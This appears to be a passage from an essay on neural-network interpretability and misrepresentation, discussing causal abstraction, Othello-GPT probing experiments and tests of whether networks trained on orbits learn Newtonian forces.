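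To test the circuit, an experimenter runs the network on two squares followed by a smile and a frown. B₁ should be 1 and B₂ should be 0, and the network answers "no". The experimenter then runs it on an input with two smiles, copies the activations that are supposed to represent B₂, and inserts them into the first run. If the circuit is right, the answer should change to "yes". If the network's answers change as predicted across all such swaps, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. It omits most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the effects of changing its parts.

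Suppose that when the network receives a smile next to a faint frown, the activations for B₂ take the value they normally have for matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that this part of the network misrepresents the two faces as the same, and that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong answer.

But the network can also be described by another circuit, in which B₂ is 1 if the faces match *or* consist of a smile and a faint frown. On that description, B₂ is correct and the network has never made a mistake about faces. This is the disjunction problem again, and the network's activations don't solve it, because they fit the second circuit perfectly and the first only approximately.

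Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons for preferring the first circuit anyway. It is simpler, and a larger system around the network might treat the answer as an error and correct it. The first circuit may also help us predict more. If the task changes from faces to arrows that point up or down, we could use it to predict that the network will still work as long as it can feed the arrows into the same comparison, whereas an odd exception for faint frowns wouldn't help us predict anything about arrows. In one study, researchers who had located variables of this kind could better predict how a language model would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

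A problem similar to Newman's arises here too. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm that solves its task if researchers may use any mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables. The mappings behind the proof are extremely contrived, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them even though they knew they existed. Most researchers therefore allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the activation space. A simple mapping is more likely to reveal something the network itself can use, but it is the researchers who choose to impose this restriction.

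When an experiment of this kind finds a misrepresentation, the experimenter has supplied the circuit and the kinds of mapping allowed. Geiger and colleagues also assume from the start what the inputs and outputs stand for. Given all this, B₂ is either right or wrong about a given pair of faces, and anyone can check which by looking at the faces.

### Othello boards

The best-known experiments on whether a network represents a world behind its data used Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves alone. In Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained the network in 2022, used the rules to work out the true position after each move, and these positions served as labels for their probes. Linear probes did badly, but slightly more complex ones misclassified fewer than 2% of squares.

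To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe read a different board, for example one with a single disc turned over. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no real game could reach, which the network could not have memorised.

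In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes could read the board after all. Li's group had labelled each disc as black or white. Nanda's group instead labelled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Changing only the labels, not the activations, revealed that the same kind of network recorded the board in a much simpler way.

The researchers also supplied the key that matches the numbers the network receives to the squares of the board. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half turn, so every legal game is still legal when the whole board is rotated that way. If the training games were random legal ones and the researchers lost the key, they could not tell from the network's activations which of two opposite corners was which. With the key and the rules, they could show that a state represented a particular square incorrectly.

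### Testing what a network readily learns

Keyon Vafa and colleagues introduced a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They examined a network's inductive bias, or how it extends what it learns from a few examples to new cases, rather than reading its states. They postulated a state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board, made up small tasks whose answers depended only on that state, and trained the network a little further on each task. If the network organises its inputs by the state of the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and be able to give different answers for lists that lead to different positions.

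The networks often failed. When the researchers trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, it sometimes produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network seemed to group positions by which moves were legal. We would expect something like this from Dalla Riva's theorem about ecological veridicality, since a code can merge states that never require different responses, and the training loss scored only the next move.

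This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. Li's group judged their alterations by the legal moves that followed, so a network that tracked only what affects the next move could have passed that test. Their probes showed that the activations contained nearly the whole board, but not that the network used all of it.

For their main example, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in new systems. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

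$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program that searches for formulas was used to summarise the network's answers. The formulas it found looked nothing like Newton's and differed from one group of solar systems to another.

The result is strong evidence that we can't infer a grasp of forces from accurate predictions of orbits. It is weaker evidence about what the network's states represented before the extra training, because the test measures what a network learns easily from a few examples. The activations could contain information about forces in a form that brief training doesn't bring out. If none of the original states represented forces, then the network didn't misrepresent them, and its predictions of the planets' positions were correct.

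*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the training can change the result. When the network predicted positions as continuous quantities and learned from slightly noisy data, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When the researchers also gave it only the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the shape of the whole orbit, and they found internal states that corresponded to Newtonian forces. They could tell a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one because they already knew both theories and could look for each in the activations.

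Even a network that had learned Newton's law could not work out the masses in kilograms from the orbits, because doubling every mass and halving G leaves every acceleration, and so every orbit, unchanged. Astronomers could not do so either until 1798, when Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead balls.
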